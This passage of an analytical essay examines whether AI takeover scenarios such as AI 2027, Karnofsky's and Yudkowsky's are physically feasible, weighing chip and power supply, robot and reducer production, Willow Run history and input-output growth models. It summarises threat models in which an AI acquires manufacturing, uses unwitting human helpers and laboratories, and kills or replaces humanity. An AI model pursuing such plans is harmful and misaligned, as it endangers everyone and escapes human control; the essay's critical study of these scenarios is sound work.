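Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, describes a takeover that needs almost no conventional factories. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would easily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure", a claim that *One does not simply replace the humans* singles out for criticism. In his example, an AI with internet access uses commercial laboratories and an unwitting helper to make a first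 microscopic factory. This factory builds tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air.

If such machines worked, most supply problems would disappear. The machines would need no mines, power stations or roads, and could get what they needed from their surroundings. But the argument then depends entirely on one technology. Yudkowsky points to earlier engineering studies, which he thinks show that such machines are physically possible, and calls his example a lower bound because a superintelligence might find something better. Neither point shows how long it would take to get from a laboratory order to a working machine, or how many attempts would fail. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* examines experimental work on mechanosynthesis, the molecule-by-molecule construction on which the idea depends, and considers whether the field is a dead end.

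Yudkowsky has argued that an AI would need its own manufacturing before it made sense to get rid of the people who keep its computers running.

### Steps that the scenarios skip

In this table, "calculated" means the text gives figures and some working, and "mentioned" means it names a source of supply without showing that the source is large enough.

| | *AI 2027* | Karnofsky | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
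| Compute | Calculated to 2027, then mentioned | Calculated | Mentioned |
| Energy | Calculated to 2026, then mentioned | Skipped | Mentioned (sunlight) |
| Manufacturing | Partly calculated (the car factory) | Mentioned (factories and robots) | Mentioned (self-copying machines) |
| Physical access | Mentioned (zones and paid workers) | Mentioned (rented property and human allies) | Mentioned (commercial laboratories and a helper) |
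| Upkeep | Mentioned | Skipped | Mentioned |

Critics on forums where these essays circulate have complained that the essays assert the hard steps without demonstrating them. They argue that new technology takes not only intelligence but also precision factories, particular materials, repeated tests and skills that people learn only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. An AI that relied on money could have its accounts frozen, and one that held territory could face a blockade.

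Defenders reply that intelligence can replace much of the trial and error. They point to video game speedrunners, who finish a game far sooner than ordinary good players, even without exploiting bugs. They add that an AI would have many technologies to choose from and would need only one that allowed such a shortcut. One defender expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of tiny machines to take between a day and five years.

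Peacetime weapons programmes are a poor guide to the fastest possible pace, and a critic who relies on them may repeat Clay's mistake in Berlin of treating the aircraft he already had as the limit. But no planner could test a schedule that ranges from a day to five years, a factor of more than 1,800. The critics have shown that figures are missing, but they haven't shown that the plans would fail.

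### What the authors say for concreteness, and how their dates have moved

Kokotajlo and colleagues share some of the critics' impatience with vague stories. They write that the project would have lost much of its value if they had only said that a superintelligence would find some way to win. Writing out every step made them notice questions they had missed, and it lets others judge years later who was right. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from more than 100 people. The experts they mention worked on AI governance and AI technology, not manufacturing or energy, which may partly explain why the compute figures are much firmer than the robot figures. They also offered prizes for rival scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones followed.

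Their case for concreteness has held up well for the early chapters, because they have been able to check those chapters against events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has advanced at 70% to 90% of the speed in the story. It also lists some misses. For example, China merges its AI projects into a single national effort in the story in mid-2026, which has not happened. Nobody can check the robot chapters this way before 2028.

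The authors have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts, but their median forecasts were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and he later moved it to about 2030. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved a related forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast is for when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the company would reach that point in mid-2027. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave about 2036 as his median for superintelligence.

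These revisions concern software and do not give a new date for the million robots a month. The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It uses an economic model in place of the car factory, but the growth it describes is hardly slower. World output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months, even though the governments have agreed to severely limit robot production.

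## Would chips and electricity slow such a scenario down?

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes before the factories. That order is possible only if AI research can speed up greatly without new chips and power stations, which take a long time to supply. In July 2026, the manufacturer GE Vernova was taking reservations for gas turbines for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*), by which time the AI in the story has killed almost everyone.

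### Research on a fixed stock of chips

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI research might advance faster than hardware production. A company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Rapid progress would therefore come from software. AI systems would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, and those researchers would find further improvements.

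The AI workforce could be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models process and produce). They equate a human researcher's working day with about 500,000 tokens, so the chips could do the work of 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems do.

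New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, software quality A grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ − β), where λ is the benefit of a larger workforce and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. They average earlier estimates for three fields of AI research and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. After that, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

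For two of the three fields, the range of uncertainty includes values at which progress would fade instead. The estimates also come from years when companies were adding chips rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to the chips. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of chips or data.

*AI 2027* accounts for the supply of chips. In June 2027, OpenBrain's 250,000 AI researchers make algorithms advance ten times as fast as they would with humans alone. But better algorithms account for only about half of normal AI progress, and the stock of chips grows at its usual pace, so overall progress is only about five times as fast. By September, 300,000 AI copies think 50 times as fast as people, equivalent to 15 million researchers, or 5,000 times the company's staff in early 2026. Yet algorithms advance only about 50 times as fast as with humans alone, because OpenBrain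 is short of compute for experiments.

Even that may be too generous, because experiments already take 25% of OpenBrain's compute, so giving them every chip would allow only four times as many. To reach 50, its researchers would have to learn at least 12 times as much from each hour of chip time, by choosing experiments better, running them at a smaller scale and stopping failures early. Long training runs are another obstacle because they can take three months or more, and OpenBrain is supposed to make a year's progress every week. In the story, OpenBrain avoids them by training its existing model continuously.

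### Can researchers replace chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra research labour can make up for a lack of compute. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when a company can easily use one in place of the other. With equal weights for the two, which is an invented simplification, their formula becomes:

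research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The table shows what happens if labour increases 1,000-fold while the chips stay the same.

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330-fold |
| 1 | about 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| close to 0 | almost none |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers without adding chips can increase research effort only up to a limit. An intelligence explosion without more chips would then require ideas to become easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

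The estimates use 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so the data show how far the companies shifted from one to the other. Using raw computing power as the measure gave a σ of 2.58. Using the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, each of which takes more computing power every year, gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

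The disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. If experiments have to grow with the models, AI researchers would need to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

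The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't matter if it was constant, but if the ratio changed over the decade, the second estimate of σ could be badly wrong. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

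*AI 2027* falls between the two estimates. With the same equal weights and σ equal to 1, 5,000 times the labour increases research effort about 71-fold, which is not far from the story's figure of 50.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI is already speeding up its own development enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. To keep accelerating this way, each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each one-point rise has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. The effect is getting stronger, so they do not rule out reaching the threshold soon. A more theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves experimental compute out of its model and warns that the model therefore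 can't show when a compute shortage would prevent an intelligence explosion.

Better software has already greatly reduced the number of chips needed for the same result. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold in seven years. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithms improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs and only 1.5 times for small ones. If so, some of the gains depended on ever larger clusters of chips, and future gains would be smaller if the clusters stopped growing.

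### Steven Byrnes and the single graphics card

These estimates are all based on the kind of AI that companies build today. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects superintelligence to come from a different kind, which would learn in a way closer to how the human brain does.

His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system that a small genome can specify. Yet people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that a relatively simple learning method, which nobody has found yet, can produce general intelligence. He guesses that a human-level AI using this method could be trained and run on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that language models needed in 2022. Once such an AI did anything impressive, he thinks it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work to turn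 it into a superintelligence.

If Byrnes is right, the supply of chips would hardly slow such a scenario down. The world might already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of such an AI. Tens of thousands of people or groups could train one, so governments would gain little by monitoring the large data centres.

Byrnes's earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, treats the human brain's computation as an upper bound on what an AI would need. A reader replying to *Foom and Doom 1* on the forum LessWrong puts a human lifetime of that computation at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $200,000. *AI 2027* gives a figure about 67 times as large for the number of operations used to train GPT-4. Many groups could pay for a human lifetime's worth now, so this kind of AI is held back by the lack of a learning method rather than by money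 or chips. Nobody can estimate how long it will take to discover that method.

Other readers were sceptical. One pointed out that several alternatives to the standard design for language models have matched it without clearly beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Another thought the boldest claims rested only on intuition. The first version of a new technology also tends to be inefficient, so an early brain-like AI might need far more than one graphics card.

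Byrnes expects human-level AI in 5 to 25 years and does not think language models will ever reach that level. Chan and colleagues report that language models now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, which makes his second belief harder to defend. But his argument about hardware could hold even if he is wrong about language models. AI systems doing research in large data centres might discover the method he has in mind, and the systems built with it would then need very few chips.

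### How long new hardware takes

More compute requires chips, memory, a building and electricity, and whichever takes longest to arrive limits how fast compute can grow. Chip plants need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced ones. The chipmaker TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

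Memory was also in short supply. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in April 2026 that the three big producers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, had sold most of that year's supply. The shortage also affected ordinary computers. According to Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here*, the price of one common type of memory rose from $110 in May 2025 to $415 in December.

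| | Reported wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips for data centres | 36 to 52 weeks, in spring 2026 | SuperDataScience's *Tokenmaxxing vs AI Hardware Bottlenecks*, a podcast |
| Large amounts of new chip-plant capacity | until 2028 | Alderson |
| GE Vernova gas turbines | until 2031 | Martucci |

A data centre also needs transformers and a grid connection before it can use its chips. In *What if we run out of capacity*, Tunguz quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who said in October 2025 that a lack of finished buildings with power might leave him with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in".

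These waits matter less than one might expect in the research phase of *AI 2027*, which lasts about 39 weeks, from fully automated coding in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. Chips ordered at the start of that phase would arrive around its end, so OpenBrain has to rely on hardware already running or on order. The speed of its research therefore depends mainly on how much it can learn from a limited number of experiments.

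Lead times are a much bigger obstacle to what follows. A turbine reserved in 2026 would arrive too late for factories in 2028, and one ordered by a superintelligence in December 2027 would be later still. But much of the wait to 2031 is probably a queue, since GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of turbines on its books. Governments in an arms race could move their own orders to the front, just as the Allies in 1944 took trucks from some divisions to keep others moving. The new zones would then get turbines sooner, but other customers would wait longer and the total supply would not grow.

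### What one gigawatt supports

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip that does the work of three H100s counts as three. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's data-centre capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and converts this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. These figures can be compared with those for the fictional OpenBrain.

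| | OpenBrain, late 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 GW | 1.9 GW |
| H100-equivalents | 2.5 million | 1.7 million |
| H100-equivalents per gigawatt | 1.25 million | about 0.9 million |

One gigawatt therefore supported about 900,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly 1.1 kilowatts each. *AI 2027*, published that April, was almost exactly right about the power but overestimated the number of chips by about 50%.

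Compute per gigawatt rises as companies install newer chips. Epoch AI expects compute to grow about 4 times in 2026 while power grows 2.5 to 3 times. If compute per gigawatt improves at the same rate in 2027, one gigawatt will support about 1.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts a world total of 100 million by then, which would need a little over 50 gigawatts. At the 2025 ratio, the same total would need about 110 gigawatts, almost as much as GE Vernova's whole backlog.

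Running AI researchers takes little electricity. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could support the equivalent of 20 million, one gigawatt could support about 10 million, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 100 million. The low end may be more realistic for research, because models work much more slowly when they have to process a lot of text at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000. Even a million researchers would be hundreds of times OpenBrain's staff, and electricity would limit the experiments they could run long before it limited how many of them there were.

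### Shortages and forecasts since 2025

AI companies have complained of shortages throughout the build-out. Tunguz's collection starts with Sam Altman, who said in February 2025 that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", the chips that run AI models. A year later Lip-Bu Tan, the head of Intel, said he expected "no relief until 2028".

The build-out nevertheless kept pace with some ambitious forecasts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that capital spending by the big cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, in line with its earlier projection. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, compared with the 6 gigawatts that *AI 2027* had given the fictional OpenBrain.

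So the companies were short of chips and power only compared with what they wanted, much as the American armies of September 1944 kept advancing on half the supplies they had asked for. The shortage did raise prices. By April 2026, renting an H100, a chip launched in 2022, cost about 30% more than it had the previous November.

Prices may rise further. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI models grows 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. At those rates, if capacity started at ten times demand, demand would overtake it in a little over two years. Epoch AI expects ordinary users to switch to smaller models, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon.

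A shortage of this kind would not necessarily slow research at the leading companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they could outbid everyone else, they would have three to five times as much compute without anyone making another chip.

Developers with fewer chips may also stay close behind. *AI 2027* gives China about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and puts the leading Chinese company about six months behind OpenBrain. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by about four months, though the gap had widened slightly. The most capable open-weight model at the time was Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model.

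## How fast could robots and factories multiply?

Chips and electricity limit the pace of AI research, but the robots that follow in *AI 2027* also need motors, gears and factory floors. In the story, new economic zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, one year after superintelligence. Two analyses from 2026 help check that date. Researchers at Epoch AI counted the factories and parts that robots need today. A physicist working for a grant-maker calculated how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, including making more machines.

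### What the world builds now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output had been growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

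The total, including vacuum cleaners, is about 50 million a year, or four million a month, which is already well above a million a month. The robots in *AI 2027* help to build factories, so the fairest comparison is with humanoids and other machines that can do manual work. The growth figure for humanoids is the least reliable in the table because output started from almost nothing. Humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing.

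Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand to estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after each surge.

| Product | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
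| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They took ratios of 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. Output of four-legged robots, for example, now grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 2.2 gives fivefold annual growth, or a doubling every five months. Humanoid output might reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, and three years of growth at wartime rates would then raise it to 10–30 million a year.

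### Gears and factory floors

Past surges don't show what would limit robot production, so Denain and Rivière also counted what a humanoid needs. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think a new factory in China could take six to nine months if money were no constraint. Elsewhere a new factory usually takes two years or more, though a car maker can refit an existing plant in six to ten months.

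Most parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint that turn fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Factories make about 2 million a year of the cycloidal type, which is common in elbows, and each humanoid in the calculation uses four:

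2,000,000 cycloidal reducers ÷ 4 per humanoid = 500,000 humanoids a year

Planetary reducers, the gears that carry the load in a robot's thighs, set the same limit. The world makes 3 million a year and each robot needs six, which is enough for 500,000 robots. That is about 30 times the robot output of 2025, but it assumes that no other industry gets any of these gears.

The limit on reducer production can rise. Making reducers requires micrometre precision, rather than the nanometre precision chips need, and doesn't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect production to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think a surge could increase it 10- to 30-fold. But changes in robot design could offset some of that gain. Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot might need at least three times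 as many reducers.

Their estimates for the end of 2030 assume that demand takes off at the end of 2027.

| Humanoids a year | Judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer output expands aggressively and factories open on schedule |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

The end of 2027 is also when superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*. Production in the scenario reaches a million humanoids a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028, which is slightly above the plausible range for the end of 2030. Output would have to grow about 60-fold in 2028, whereas the fastest growth in the wartime table is less than fivefold. Making that many humanoids would take 48 million cycloidal reducers a year, 24 times current production.

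Factory space and labour look easier. At the density that Denain and Rivière use, about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, the scenario needs about 130 million square feet, or about 24 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them all at once would take roughly 50,000 workers, which is few in a country where AI has just put millions out of work. The difficulty is time, because the zones open in mid-2028, which leaves about six months, and the fastest factory in the comparison took eight.

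Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. Superintelligent designers might get around the gear shortage with robots that need fewer reducers, and simple grippers already do precise work when the software is good. So the study doesn't rule out a million humanoids a month in 2028, but it shows how much the AI would have to improve on human managers in one year. If the AI only matched the pace of a well-run human effort, the story's robots would arrive two years late or a little more, which would delay the takeover but not prevent it.

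### Willow Run's real timetable

Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* uses Willow Run, Ford's wartime bomber plant in Michigan, as the precedent for going faster. The dates below come from a published *Chronology* of the plant, and the monthly output for 1943 comes from Sherman in the Belleville Area Independent.

| Date | Event | Months since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1941 | Letters of intent for B-24 bombers | 0 |
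| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 2 |
| 10 September 1942 | First B-24 | 19 |
| January 1943 | 31 aircraft in the month | 23 |
| June 1943 | 190 aircraft in the month | 28 |
| March 1944 | One aircraft every 63 minutes | 37 |

Alexander's summary, that Willow Run was building a bomber an hour three years after the request, is accurate if only working hours are counted. In April 1944, two shifts a day built 453 aircraft in 468 hours, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. But the first aircraft came only halfway through the three years, and reaching full speed took the other half. In August 1943, critics were calling the plant "Will it Run", and the Army Air Forces were still confronting Ford about missed schedules.

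In *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame*, Epperson describes what went wrong. Consolidated Aircraft, which had designed the B-24, had no up-to-date blueprints, so Ford's engineers spent four months drawing new ones. The army changed the design eight times between September 1940 and December 1941, and kept changing it after production began. Each change was expensive because Ford relied on special tools built for a fixed design. One of these tools, a 70-foot fixture, did in hours nearly a hundred operations that had taken Consolidated 19 days.

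There was also too little housing for the workers. Ypsilanti had 12,000 people, and the plant came to employ more than 42,000. Some workers slept in chicken coops or tar-paper shacks. At the start of 1943, Ford was hiring 1,800 people a month while 1,600 left.

A superintelligent manager could presumably have drawn the blueprints in an afternoon, planned the housing in advance, and copied each lesson to every workstation at once. That might have saved a lot of time, since Ford's output more than doubled between June 1943 and April 1944, while its workforce shrank by a third in the year to June 1944. But two of Ford's troubles could easily recur in *AI 2027*, where the designs are generations ahead of anything in production and displaced workers pour into new zones. The desert that Alexander suggests as a site would have even less spare housing than Ypsilanti.

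Kokotajlo and colleagues assume conversion about five times faster than in wartime. At that speed, Willow Run would have produced its first aircraft less than four months after breaking ground, instead of 17. Tesla took eight months in Shanghai, which shows that human managers can already work twice as fast as Willow Run did. The AI would have to be roughly two and a half times as fast as Tesla, at two dozen sites whose suppliers were all expanding at the same time.

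### Input-output tables

Epoch's method works for the first few years, while robots are a small industry inside a human economy. Estimating how fast a robot economy could grow once it had to make everything for itself requires knowing what each industry needs from all the others.

Damon Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, takes that approach in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The article summarises a longer series of calculations from the same year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.

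His main source is an input-output table. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and government statisticians turn the answers into a grid with a row and a column for each industry. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The latest full set covers 402 industries in 2017.

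The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. War planners then used it to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. They could now make, industry by industry, the count that Kuznets had made from national totals in 1942.

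The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. In outline, every industry's output has to cover three uses:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together if none of their output goes to consumption.

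Payback time is how long equipment must run to produce as much as was used up in making it. An invented economy with two industries, steel and machines, illustrates this. Robots do all the work and count as machines, and nothing wears out. A machine in the steel industry makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in the machine industry makes two new machines a year, each from 5 tonnes of steel. Each new machine therefore takes half a machine-year of assembly and half a machine-year of steelmaking, so the payback time is one year.

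| 100 machines, divided between | Steel made per year | New machines per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in steel, 50 in machines | 500 tonnes | 100 |
| 60 in steel, 40 in machines | 600 tonnes (200 unused) | 80 |
| 40 in steel, 60 in machines | 400 tonnes (all used) | 80 |

The even split is best because any other split leaves either steel or machines idle. New machines immediately start making more machines, so the stock grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year and doubles every 8.3 months. In general, the doubling time is 0.69 times the payback time.

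A real economy doesn't start with the best mix. Suppose that 90 of the 100 machines make steel, most of it for other purposes, and only 10 make machines. Those 10 build 20 new machines a year. If every new machine makes more machines, using steel diverted from those other purposes, the economy reaches an even split between steelmaking and machine-making after 13 months. The total number of machines first doubles after a little over 14 months, and each later doubling takes 8.3 months.

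### Doubling every year

Using the 2017 tables and replacing workers with robots, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The doubling time is still well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things. Tables for other rich countries give similar answers. The automated economy could grow this fast mainly because it could reinvest much more of its output. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be free to staff them. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

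The detailed version in the series accounts for the cost of robots and chips, poorer ores, and delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. In this version, output doubles in about 14 months if factories run as they would in a national emergency, and in about nine if they never stop.

An economy set up to grow as fast as possible would make mostly machinery, metals, energy and buildings, and few consumer goods. America's economy has a very different mix, so, like the badly balanced economy above, it would start slowly. Binder modelled the change industry by industry and found that electricity generation would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. Electricity generation would grow slowly because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Even an economy that reinvested everything could not double its electricity within two years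 of full automation. Robot numbers would reach tens of millions within a few years.

This is hard to reconcile with the later chapters of *AI 2027*. By early 2030, little more than two years after superintelligence, the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. With present production methods, the United States would not yet have doubled its electricity supply. The wartime precedent alone therefore can't justify the scenario's date, which depends on new technology that its superintelligences invent.

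In the scenario, the young robot economy also grows faster by taking over existing equipment. In Binder's model, scrapping and reusing old buildings and machines makes electricity double a few months sooner at most. Much of what a country owns is housing, which doesn't help build factories, and people are still using most of the rest. But a small robot sector could double very quickly at first by buying from the large economy around it. In the same model, machinery and metal production double within months.

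### Forethought's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, reaches a similar growth rate by rougher methods. It divides the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers through phones and cameras, which might raise physical output about tenfold. This estimate combines a doubling from better individual work, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling as office workers move to manual jobs. Next, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines do the building.

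One of Forethought's two estimates for the second stage starts from the value American manufacturing adds each year, which is about half the value of its physical capital. At that rate, manufacturing would need about two years to replace itself. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

The other estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000. It works day and night, twice as well as an average labourer who earns $40,000 a year, so it does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Five months is too optimistic as a doubling time, because the robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If a company spreads the cost of a factory over ten years but the number of robots doubles every year, the factory has to pay for itself ten times as fast. New factories would also have to be built in weeks. These corrections lengthen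 the doubling time to between one and two years. Forethought then shortens it to about one year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers.

Several sources now give a figure of about a year, but they overlap. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting the first method, and *AI 2027* refers readers to Forethought's work. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they had been produced separately.

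Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. In many industries, cost halves after output has doubled a few times. If the cost of robots halved after every three doublings, and growth then went twice as fast, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The total would never pass six years, no matter how many doublings were added, so some physical limit has to intervene first. Forethought guesses that the limit is a doubling time of days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. It presents this work as a rough research note and cautions that the whole process slows down if any essential kind of equipment gets cheaper more slowly than robots do.

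### Payback time and delay

Delays in the supply chain matter more as growth gets faster. A machine that starts work a year late loses little in an economy that grows 2% a year. In an economy that doubles every year, it has missed a whole doubling. If every new machine has to wait before it starts work, the simple rule becomes:

growth rate × payback time = e^(−growth rate × delay)

The right-hand side is how much a late machine is worth compared with one that starts immediately. The table applies the formula to an economy like the invented one above.

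| Payback time | No delay | Three-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | doubles in 8.3 months | 10.2 months | 14.7 months |
| 6 months | 4.2 months | 5.9 months | 9.8 months |
| 5 weeks | 0.8 months | 2.2 months | 4.8 months |

Cutting the payback time tenfold, from a year to about five weeks, makes growth ten times as fast if construction and transport cause no delay, but only about three times as fast if they cause a one-year delay. Very fast growth therefore depends even more on quick construction and transport than on productive machines.

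Binder's most extreme result is for solar power. He designed a minimal system for rapid economic growth, with thin panels that last one year instead of 25, some storage, and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. Building it takes about 0.9 megajoules of energy per watt of average output. A watt is one joule per second, so the system needs 900,000 seconds, or about ten days, to deliver as much energy as was used to build it. Today's large solar installations take about a year.

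The shortest possible doubling time for this design is 16 days, including the energy to build the factories and delays along the supply chain. His other designs have doubling times from about ten days to a month. They rely on perovskite tandem solar cells, which nobody has yet produced on a large scale.

This figure of weeks applies only to energy. Binder also calculated that the whole economy would double in about five and a half months instead of seven if energy were free and factories made everything else by present methods, without the offices and services that exist only for human workers. Steelworks and machine tools would then replace power as the main limit on growth. Doubling the whole economy in weeks would take comparable redesigns of most heavy industry, and he admits that robots, vehicles and chips are much harder to analyse this way than solar panels.

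### Robots that can do everything

The model's largest assumption is that machines can do every job in production. The machines' price matters less. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock, replaces labour costing $30 an hour, and pays for itself in about six weeks. The article says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly slow growth. But in the series, with factories running as they do today, that rise lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years. Growth would still be far faster than any large economy has ever achieved.

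Some tasks may be impossible to automate. Binder argues that if humans still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it runs out of people, because everyone who loses another job can move to that one. This assumes that those people have the right skills and live in the right places, but even if only half of them could do the work, production could still grow tenfold. The argument is much weaker if humans must do a large share of the tasks. If they must do one in three, production can only triple before it runs out of people.

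Binder points out that standard economic objections often don't address how fast robots and factories could multiply. Childcare and live music may well become expensive compared with manufactured goods, and new ideas may get harder to find, but neither would stop robots from building more steelworks with 2017 methods.

### Old methods, chips and ore

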